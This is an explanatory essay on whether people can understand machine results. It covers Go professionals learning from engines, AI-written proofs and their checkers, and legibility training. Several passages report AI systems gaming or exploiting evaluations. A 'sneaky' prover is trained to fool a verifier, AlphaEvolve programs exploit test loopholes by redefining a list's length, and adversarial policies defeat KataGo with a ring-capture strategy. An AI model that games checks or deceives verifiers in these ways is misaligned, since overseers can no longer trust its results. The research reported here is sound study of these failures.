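Fan Hui, the European champion, lost to AlphaGo in private before its match with Lee Sedol. Scientific American reports that he said those games made him see Go "completely differently", and that his world ranking rose steeply. But Fan went on to advise DeepMind and kept playing against AlphaGo, so he had the kind of access that other professionals got only later.

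In *Unleashing human potential*, a summary for general readers, Minkyu Shin gives AlphaGo much of the credit for pushing players to experiment. But Shin's 2021 paper suggests that later programs were mainly responsible.

The two research teams date the turning point eight months apart, but their results are compatible. From a fitted trend, Choi and colleagues estimate that the improvement was only about 0.15 points in the spring of 2017 and had grown to about 1.3 points by the end of 2019. So players seem to have learned gradually, as stronger programs and better training tools became available.

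### Could something else have caused the improvement?

A stronger generation of newcomers can't account for the improvement in move quality, because the studies adjust for differences between players, in effect comparing each player with their own earlier play. Young players do improve with age, but the younger and older groups showed similar trends in move quality until 2017.

Age is a bigger problem for the evidence on winning. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Choi and colleagues grouped players by their age in February 2017, so players stayed in the same group as they got older. A player who was 16 in 2015 was 20 by 2019 and would probably have won more games against ageing opponents even without an engine. After statistical adjustments, the rise was 2.4 percentage points.

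Players might also have improved just by practising more. To test this, Choi and colleagues looked at Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, and found no improvement after its release. This doesn't rule out extra practice as the explanation, since few professionals would have practised against a program they could easily beat. A strong opponent available at any hour could help even a player who never studies its evaluations.

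Some of the improvement after the first few moves could also come from extra thinking time. In their study of corner sequences, Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the opening, which they have prepared at home, and more on the later stages.

None of the studies had a clean control group or records of who used which program. But the quality of play had been flat for 66 years and rose when strong engines arrived, first among the players most likely to use them. Engines are by far the most plausible cause, though it is much less clear what the players learned from them.

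### The engine as yardstick

All these scores have a circularity problem, because the researchers measure players against an engine and the players train with engines. Anyone who copies KataGo's move gets a decision quality of 100, whether or not they know why the move is good. Choi and colleagues even scored the games with Leela Zero, one of the programs the players were studying.

Cheating is the extreme case. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Shin, Kim and Kim, applies the same measure to a match between professionals in which AI-aided cheating occurred. The measure can be useful for studying both learning and cheating, but a high score doesn't show whether a player has learned something or is secretly receiving moves.

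The circularity is less of a problem for the claim that the moves got better. Engines now beat every professional in even games, so a move that an engine rates highly is usually strong, although the programs have some known weaknesses. It is still unclear whether players understand the moves.

Professional players certainly copy engines more than they used to. Choi and colleagues found that players chose the engine's first suggestion more often after February 2017. The increase was larger among younger players than older ones, by 3.1 percentage points for the first suggestion, 2.5 for the top three, and 1.8 for the top five. This is convincing evidence that the improvement came from engines, but we would also expect it if players were memorizing the best move.

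### When play leaves familiar patterns

Shin and colleagues ran several checks to see whether memorization could explain all of the improvement. In one, they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had also improved. But engines usually show several good moves, and Leela Zero's top choice may be KataGo's second, so the remaining moves could still include memorized ones.

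Players also got better at replying to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred moves. A player who had learned only one sequence of best moves would have no prepared reply, so this is better evidence that players learned more than a single sequence. However, players also prepare for likely departures. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said in 2019 that he used engines partly to predict his opponents' early moves.

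Decision quality also improved between moves 21 and 50, when players could rarely have memorized the best move. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in the database contains.

This argument doesn't account for new boards made up of familiar corners. If each of the four corners had ten popular sequences, for example, they could combine in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ways, even before anyone varied the order of the moves. Most of these boards would be new, but a player who had memorized the ten sequences would recognize every corner. The player would still need judgement to choose a sequence that suits the other three corners.

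Shin and colleagues also found that the rise in novelty remained when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and when they added 600,000 engine moves to the database as if they had been played before 2016. At sixty moves per game, though, the added moves amount to only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own computers.

They conclude that memorization can't be the only explanation, and the checks together support this. Memorization could account for the result of any one check, but accounting for all of them would take a lot of it. Professionals seem to have become better at judging positions early in the game, helped by a large stock of prepared sequences.

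This better judgement didn't carry over to the rest of the game, at least not by early 2020, when Shin, Kim and Kim's data end. If players had absorbed general principles from the engines, one might expect some benefit after their fiftieth move. The researchers suggest that the middle game is too complex, and varies too much from one game to the next, for players to learn much from an engine. The middle game also depends heavily on calculation, so a player could understand an engine's ideas and still lose the fight that follows.

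### A match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, with a handicap of two extra stones at the start. According to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026), he lost the first game badly after an unexpected move in the opening, then won the other two, the last by 11.5 points.

The second game is the most informative about understanding. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points and explains that Shin Jin-seo wanted to protect this lead. He opened with the "flying dagger", a large corner pattern named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, because it fills a lot of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. An engine's evaluation doesn't give that reason. Shin applied what he knew about the pattern's effect on the rest of the board to a purpose of his own.

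The conditions helped him. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Nobody played a comparable match before AlphaGo, so the result doesn't show how much of his strength came from studying engines. 羊城晚报 also points out that human players are still better off avoiding fights with an engine. If the engine starts one, it has almost certainly calculated how to continue.

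### Why professionals now play alike

The new openings are better by the engines' measure, but less varied. For about fifteen years, the four most popular corner sequences had a combined share of 8% to 13%. After 2017 this rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also summed the squares of all the shares, which gives an index that rises when a few sequences dominate. It went from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

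This can be true even as novelty rises, because the novelty index compares a whole game with past games, while the corner study compares corners with one another in the same year. If players all replace the old sequences with the same few new ones, their games can differ more from those of 2010 while becoming more similar to each other.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences started by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten made up about 4% and 2.5%, respectively. Choi and colleagues infer that top players are better at grasping the "why" behind an engine's suggestions.

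That may be true, but the figures only show that top players adopted the suggestions more often. They had the most to gain from a program stronger than themselves, and their opponents will punish an outdated opening. Although they adopted more suggestions, their moves improved slightly less than those of weaker professionals in the team's other study.

Professionals choosing the same openings doesn't prove that they are imitating engines. If one sequence is best, players who understand the corner will all arrive at it. But engines often rate several openings as nearly equal, and players who judged for themselves would probably vary more in which ones they chose. The common choice is also safer, because an opponent may have prepared for the alternatives.

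### Moves that players cannot explain

Professionals used to replay a game together and argue about which move had been the mistake. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said that engines had made this practice "almost meaningless", because the drop in winning probability identifies the mistake at once. He also said that engines were of limitless help to him. But players had to give reasons in the old discussions, and they can now identify a mistake from the percentage without giving any.

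He now studies with KataGo every morning. Live in the Future describes him following the blue spot that marks the engine's preferred move and rearranging the stones to understand it, which he has called "almost like an ascetic practice". According to the same article, his moves match the engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Many of the moves that don't match may be just as good.

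Other players may put less effort into finding the reasons behind an engine's moves. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that professionals train to reproduce those moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the engine's thinking. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, objects that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art (MIT Technology Review, quoted in a forum post, *Article*, towforce, 2026).

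The same post reports that even top players, including Shin Jin-seo, don't understand all of the engines' moves. One of them, Kim, said that the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Professionals have found good reasons for some moves, such as the early corner invasion. With others, they are like a reader who can check every line of EQP's proof without seeing why anyone would write it. Nobody knows how many moves belong in each group, because none of these studies asked players to explain the moves they had adopted.

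## Can AI systems supply the missing explanations?

Go players get a move and a winning percentage from their engines and have to work out the reason for the move themselves. AI proofs give people a text to read, but there are too few people to read them all. AI systems write much faster than people, so they might write the explanations. Researchers have tried having a model rewrite a checked proof, training a model to write readable solutions from the start, and giving people and models a shared word for an idea that has no name.

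### Rewriting a checked proof

Turning a formal proof into prose is easier than the reverse. According to *AIProver* (2026), this is because a formal proof includes every assumption and the name of every fact it uses, so the writer only has to put what is already there into words.

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) describes a method for translating Lean proofs into natural language. A Lean proof is a series of commands, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For each command, the system picks a sentence template, and a language model fills in the blanks using plain-English descriptions of the library theorems involved. Working from the bottom up, the system then summarizes the steps that prove each intermediate claim into a short proof, and includes these short proofs in the full one.

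One of the researchers judged 1,242 step descriptions by hand. More than 80% were correct with the templates, compared with about half without them. The researchers used a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better, but describing a long proof correctly requires a very low error rate per step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, a description of the 104 steps in Wolfram's proof of commutativity would be free of errors only about 35% of the time.

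According to *AIProver*, the usual mistakes are omissions and inaccurate paraphrases. Its system therefore has a second model compare the prose with the formal proof. *MerLean* (2026), which covers quantum computation, withholds the original paper from the model that writes the prose, so the model can't copy the paper's explanation. *MerLean* also highlights any assumption that Lean has not verified.

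Even a perfect translation of a proof can fail to explain it. A translation of EQP's proof, for example, would show which expression to substitute at each step, as Fitelson did in 1997, but not why.

AI proofs may also need more rewriting than human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models re-proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only earlier results. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the standard English translation. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up" and suggest it may help explain why AI proofs are hard to read. The instructions may account for part of the difference, because they required the models to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many obvious axioms unstated. About 68% of Claude Opus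 4.6's proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in level of detail.

A technique from software might make machine proofs easier to understand. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) describes a 1980s thesis project that searched computer programs for familiar patterns and replaced each with a call to a named routine. The programs became shorter and used concepts that programmers already knew. An AI could do the same to a proof, replacing a long derivation from the axioms with the name of a known theorem. Letovsky suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length when it can cite standard definitions and theorems from a shared library. This measure would work well for Euclid, but Wolfram's nine-step NAND proof was short by that standard and still very hard to follow.

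### Asking questions about a proof

Readers can also explore a proof interactively. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built a tool that links each sentence of a written proof to an AI-generated Lean proof. A reader picks a number and sees every step worked out for that number, with values computed by Lean. Clicking on a fact shows where it comes from and which later steps use it. If the number violates an assumption, the tool marks the steps that fail.

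Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and a chatbot. They then answered questions from memory, averaging 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better with the tool at putting scrambled proof steps in order.

One of the theorems was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. For example, 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 + 1 = 25. In the proof, the outer factors multiply to p = n² + 3n and the inner factors to p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)².

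The students had to say how the theorem generalizes. Kambhamettu and colleagues quote one answer of median quality from each group. The student with the tool wrote that one can change the spacing between the factors and adjust the added constant. The student with the chatbot kept the +1. When the spacing is 2, for example, 1 · 3 · 5 · 7 + 1 is 106, which isn't a square, but adding 16 instead gives 121, which is 11². In general, a spacing of r requires adding r⁴.

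This is good evidence that the tool helped people apply an idea to new cases, but only for short, human-written proofs. The developers also had to revise their prompts several times before the tool worked properly on some of these proofs.

### Training a model to be readable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

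The researchers then trained models in a game with repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tries to write convincing wrong ones.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones, and the prover trains against it.

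Suppose the verifier gives three solutions scores of 5, 3 and 1, for an average of 3. The highest-scoring solution is 2 points above average, so in the helpful role it earns a reward of 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other two earn −1 whether or not they are correct. The prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing. In the sneaky role, the highest-scoring solution instead earns 2 if it is wrong and −2 if it is correct.

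Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. It failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, and when it was as large as the prover.

Making solutions more readable reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy in that experiment at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution convincingly without changing the answer. In their own test, with smaller models, the solver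 got 57.0% of answers right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%.

Separating the two jobs looks like the right approach, since a mathematician's notes and published proof are also separate texts. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to read. They also call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, so a "faithful" translation could give completely different reasons.

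Both experiments use training to make checking easier. But a reader who can spot an error in 45 seconds may still be unable to explain the solution, and a proof that Lean has verified has no errors left to spot. A more useful game, which neither paper tries, might reward an explanation when a weaker model can solve related problems after reading it, much as the student networks learned AlphaZero's chess concepts.

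### New words for machine concepts

An idea from a game engine may have no name in any human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should give such ideas new words. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which they say rests on a concept people don't yet understand. Even if existing words can describe anything at sufficient length, they argue, long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" also gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse".

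A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word, use it in prompts, and adjust only that word's numbers until the prompts produce the intended kind of answer. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word, so it loses no accuracy there.

In one experiment, researchers trained a new word to represent the kind of answer that the model Gemma rates highly. They had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 when it was prompted for "extremely good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it was prompted for "extremely not good" ones. When prompted for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which fits the low ratings it often gave refusals.

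A new word still needs a definition that people can understand. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a model to describe its new words, then put each description into the prompt in place of the word. On average across seven simple concepts, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%.

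But a description can work on a model and still mislead a person. The model listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also worked on a different model, though no English speaker uses the word that way. For a word trained on deliberately incorrect answers, the description was a request for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. This description scored 127%, meaning it made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples, but a person reading it would conclude that the word means gibberish.

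People chose nearly all of these concepts, so the results provide little evidence about ideas that only a machine has. Later work such as *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses the method mainly to control models. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people its concepts in conversation, adapting to what each person knows. They acknowledge that this approach is less suitable when a model might be deceptive, and that it is hard to evaluate because the person's replies affect the result.

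### When a fluent explanation is wrong

No program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) points out that ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition, so there is no automatic way to compare a text with its formal version.

Here is an invented explanation of the perfect-square theorem: "The product of four consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 24. Every odd square is one more than a multiple of 8. So adding 1 to the product gives a square." The first two sentences and the theorem are true, but the theorem doesn't follow from those sentences. For example, 72 is a multiple of 24, but 73 isn't a square.

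In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a mathematician's account of working with these models, Idrissi (2026) warns that polish can make such gaps harder to notice. Idrissi saves time by asking two or three other models to look for errors, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation because models tend to make related mistakes. This tendency is also a reason for caution about *AIProver*'s second model.

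One way to test an explanation is to turn it back into a formal proof. A strict formalizer would get stuck on the "So" in the example above, but a capable model might instead find its own proof, which Lean would accept. Kambhamettu and colleagues found a harmless case of this with the theorem that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n. The written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), but the Lean proof substituted 2k + 1 for n. An explanation therefore passes only if the formal proof follows it step by step and uses the facts presented as important.

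People could do this translation themselves, but it is difficult. In a study that predates today's coding agents, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026, *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*) had seven people formalize written proofs with and without AI tools. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, but one problem remained unsolved even with them.

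A better test is whether readers can solve new cases, such as the one with a spacing of 2. The false explanation gives them no way to find the 16. This test takes more effort because it needs readers, a comparison group without the explanation, and suitable new problems. Using models as readers would take less effort, but the "lack" example shows that models can respond to words in ways people don't.

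### The physicists' strategy

Specialists can also rederive parts of a proof with methods they already trust. Scardicchio and Sondhi recommend this for machine-generated proofs and demonstrate it on a difficult human proof in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026). The human proof shows that disorder can prevent normal heat flow in a chain of quantum spins. It simplifies the description of the chain in steps, and a step fails if some spins can flip at almost no energy cost. The proof requires that the probability of every step succeeding on a stretch of chain fall no faster than exponentially with the length of the stretch.

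The two physicists computed this chance directly for chains of up to 32 spins, using about 36,000 core hours. The failure rate dropped quickly from one step to the next, as the proof requires. They also found that the proof's bound on the total failure rate is 10 to 15 times too high.

They derived the first rate by hand. Flipping one spin changes the energy by 2|h ± J ± J′|, where h is the local field and J and J′ are the couplings to its neighbours, all random numbers between −1 and 1. The step fails if this change is smaller than t, the strength of the term that flips spins. For small t, the probability of this is 3t/8 for each of the four sign combinations, so the rate is 3t/2 per spin. A reader can follow this calculation and see what kind of event the proof has to control.

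For a machine proof, Scardicchio and Sondhi would first check that the formal statement matches the physical claim. They would then test enough of the key steps to understand how the proof works, using simulations, hand calculations and independent code, with AI help where useful. This testing cannot replace a proof checker, because it covers only some steps and, in their example, only short chains. But it can show why a result holds and how large the effects are, which a checker cannot.

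Someone also has to know which steps are key. Two of the proof's authors spent most of a week explaining it to physicists in Oxford before this work began. A machine proof may have no author who can explain it, so an AI guide could be most useful for finding the steps that people should rederive.

### Making sense of results during the search

Researchers who take part in an AI system's search can start looking for explanations before the search ends. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve's language models repeatedly modify a program to improve its score on a test the user specifies.

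The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly looked at scores, the mathematical objects the programs built, and pictures of those objects. AI-written summaries were vague, but they helped the mathematicians decide which programs to examine closely. This is a modest, realistic use for AI explanations, since an error in a summary may only waste some time.

The mathematicians also had to watch for programs that exploited loopholes in the test. One program got a high score by creating a new kind of list and changing what its "length" meant. Even when an improvement was genuine, one user couldn't tell whether it was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Another let an experiment run longer to see whether simpler solutions would appear.

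## Is it sound to accept a result before anyone understands it?

People already use machine results that nobody can fully explain. Some mathematicians take the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as a step in their own arguments without having read its proof, and Go professionals play moves whose purpose they can't state. The case for doing this has three premises:

1. The checker passes only valid results.
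2. The statement it checked is the one people meant.
3. People who use the result rely on that statement and nothing more.

If all three premises are true, the result is safe to use now and understanding can wait. The conclusion does follow, but how often the premises are true differs for theorems, game strategies and engineering designs.

An AI system might design a controller for the pump in a water tank, with a formal proof that the tank never overflows. The proof assumes that at most 5 litres flow in per second and that the pump can remove 6.

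### Does the checker pass only valid results?

For theorems, it is very nearly sound to accept a result before anyone understands it. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, give the best case against doing so in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 2026 the proof checker Lean accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nanoda, another checker written independently, also missed such errors because it had the same blind spot as Lean.

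Extra checkers help only if they fail in different ways. If two checkers each miss one invalid proof in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same one about once in a million invalid proofs. If they share a flaw, both could still miss the same one in 1,000.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn that formal libraries build on one another, so one false lemma could invalidate every result that depends on it. The danger is real, but formal proofs are easier to recheck than a century of refereed papers. Once the developers fix a bug in the checker, anyone can run the stored proofs through it again and see which ones fail. DeMillo and Lipton also say readers must trust the language model that wrote the proof, but readers don't need to trust the model if the checker works.

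Human checking has a worse record than people tend to assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the example of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians announced it was complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages to close. No referee ever read the whole proof. Fukui, a psychiatrist, also describes submitting a proof about magic squares to a journal. The referee doubted it but couldn't say where the error was, and suggested using the proof assistant Lean. Formalizing the last step forced Fukui to state a claim that the manuscript had never proved.

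The premise is much weaker for strategies. Programs have solved Go outright only on small boards, such as 5 × 5 in 2003. Even an exhaustive search depends on the hardware working correctly. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) puts the chance of a silent processor error in its largest run at about two in a million, and the risk from defective processor cores at about one in a thousand.

On the full board, people can only test an engine on a sample of games. Suppose it wins 1,000 in a row. An engine with a true loss rate of 0.3% would do this only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. This estimate holds only for opponents like those in the sample, and an opponent who plays in a completely different way could win every game.

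The tank controller can be accepted on the same grounds as a theorem, because it comes with a formal proof. Most engineering designs don't, so engineers have to test them on a sample of conditions.

### Is the checked statement the one people meant?

Mathematicians have long made mistakes with definitions. DeMillo and Lipton use the example of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cubical hollow inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had only ordinary solids in mind, and mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded the others. But the example supports formal proof more than DeMillo and Lipton allow. If someone had tried to prove Euler's formula in Lean for every solid with flat faces,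 the proof would have failed, and the failure would have pointed to the missing condition.

A subtler mismatch can survive a successful check. According to Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, one turned up in Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The result bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by

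π/√18 + c/r

Hales's argument allowed c to depend on the packing, while the intended statement needed one c for all packings. Both versions give the right limit for any single packing as r grows, but only the intended one shows how large r must be for the error to be small for every packing at once.

AI proofs make this problem more common because they introduce many new definitions. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the files contained 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, so a person had to read less than 0.3% of the total. But the statements contained 218 definitions written specially for them, including one of the complexity class NP. OpenAI's records listed the reviewer as an AI agent.

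Within a day, somebody challenged one of the ten, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups, arguing that the groups in it didn't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, which other people suspected a machine had written. Four weeks later, the dispute was still open.

Kallel and El Louadi take this as evidence that a proof checker can't settle such questions. But they also say that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean had already settled that point, because it would have rejected a proof about groups that failed the condition. Only the other definitions could still be wrong, and checking those requires someone who knows both Lean and this area of algebra.

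Their comparison with May is more convincing. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, five mathematicians published a version of the argument the same day, having digested and verified it themselves. Someone who reads an argument closely has to know what its objects are, and so checks the statement along the way. That incidental check is lost when a program checks the steps instead.

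Kallel and El Louadi also adapt an argument James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988 to argue that no program could ever take over the job of comparing a formal statement with an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to decide whether that version was right, so the process can only end with a human judgement.

This seems correct, but one judgement can cover many theorems that share definitions, as the Riemann hypothesis does with the rest of Lean's standard library. By contrast, when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer looked at OpenAI's October results four days after their release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

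Whether a program has won a game of Go can depend on the scoring rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first trained a program that won 99.9% of its games against the engine KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The games were scored by computer rules, which leave dead stones on the board, so KataGo's territory around a few enemy stones didn't count. Two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and that KataGo had won. KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was playing by, but few players would call the result a loss.

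The tank controller could meet its proven specification, "never overflows", by keeping the tank permanently empty, which would be useless if the tank holds a town's drinking water. Kallel and El Louadi make the same point about security software, where a proof shows that the code meets its specification but not that the specification describes what security requires.

### Do people rely on anything else?

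A mathematician who uses a theorem as one step in a proof needs only its statement. For example, OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture. Researchers had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, many optimization problems are too hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. Those results no longer depend on an unproved conjecture, whether or not anyone has read the proof. But mathematicians also like to write that "the same argument" proves a variant, and for that they need the proof.

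Designs are riskier, because nobody can list every condition they might face. If a storm brings in 8 litres per second, the proof about the tank remains valid, but the tank overflows. The engineers relied on the 5-litre assumption, and a proof checker does not test whether that assumption holds in practice.

When nobody understands a design, people may not know what they are relying on. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure part of a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit worked, but some of the cells it needed had no wired connection to the rest, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. It was using physical quirks of the silicon that no designer would have chosen. Someone who had seen only the test results would have expected the circuit to work anywhere.

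### How an amateur beat superhuman Go programs

The same can happen with a strategy that has passed far more tests, such as KataGo's. After Wang and colleagues patched the passing mistake, their first program lost all 1,000 games, and they then trained a second one.

This program lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before losing the ring.

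KataGo looks ahead one position at a time, and each step is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, it already plays well beyond human strength, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour even on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A ranking based on average results would put it far below KataGo, and no one could tell from that ranking that KataGo could lose to it.

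The Financial Times puts Kellin Pelrine, the amateur on the team, one level below the top amateur ranking. After studying the program's games, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other leading engines.

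This is one of the clearest recoveries of a machine's strategy. Pelrine could follow it, explain it, reproduce it alone and apply it to engines that the program had never trained against. The attacking program did no better when it searched beyond its usual 600 visits, so its strategy seems to depend on an idea that a person can learn rather than on calculation too deep for a person to match. That is probably why the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had a much harder time than Pelrine.

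The cause has been harder to find. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. KataGo's activations were similar up to layer 25 of its network, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same places. This shows roughly where the misjudgement happens, but not why KataGo learned it.

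KataGo's developer suggested that the engine might have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for long rings. The network is convolutional, so it builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by training a strong engine with a transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. That engine also lost to the ring strategy. They now suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only copies of itself may rarely see positions it misjudges.

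They also tested two other defences. The developer had added ring positions to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. They then trained new attacks against each version:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
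| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New trick with two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network (a separate engine) | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

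The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attack in the table won only 4% of its games when the engine had 4,096 visits. Each engine could learn to beat any fixed attack with little training, but then it lost to a variation that looks almost the same to a person.

Understanding KataGo better might not have prevented all this. Thousands of players had studied its games without finding the flaw, and it was found by a program built to look for weaknesses, so it makes sense to test machine strategies against hostile opponents as well as ordinary ones. But understanding helped a great deal afterwards. According to Tseng and colleagues, people who know the idea can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack. The engines were trained on huge numbers of examples and still didn't learn a rule that covered the next variation.

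### The view that proof is a social process

A theorem with a sound formal proof has no hidden weakness of this kind, but some critics think that people who accept unread proofs misunderstand what a proof is.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic argument that computer verifications can't earn the confidence that mathematicians have in an ordinary theorem. They argued that a proof on paper is weak evidence at first, because mathematicians make mistakes all the time. It becomes strong evidence as other people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere, since one of them will probably run into any error it contains. Nobody does any of this with computer verifications, they argued, because they are too long and dull.

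In *The Industrialization of Noise*, two of the three apply this to OpenAI's October release. They see a proof as a message between people, and a machine-checked proof as a single bit of information, verified or not. They write that an unreadable proof "fails to function as a proof at all." As a test, they propose that an AI company pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions from the audience.

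De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, rely less on the risk of error. They argue that proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. A mathematician usually trusts colleagues' results, but could in principle check the proofs without help. This is possible only if the proofs are intelligible and people can share them. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs have long been the ideal of certainty, but think the flood of AI-written ones may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

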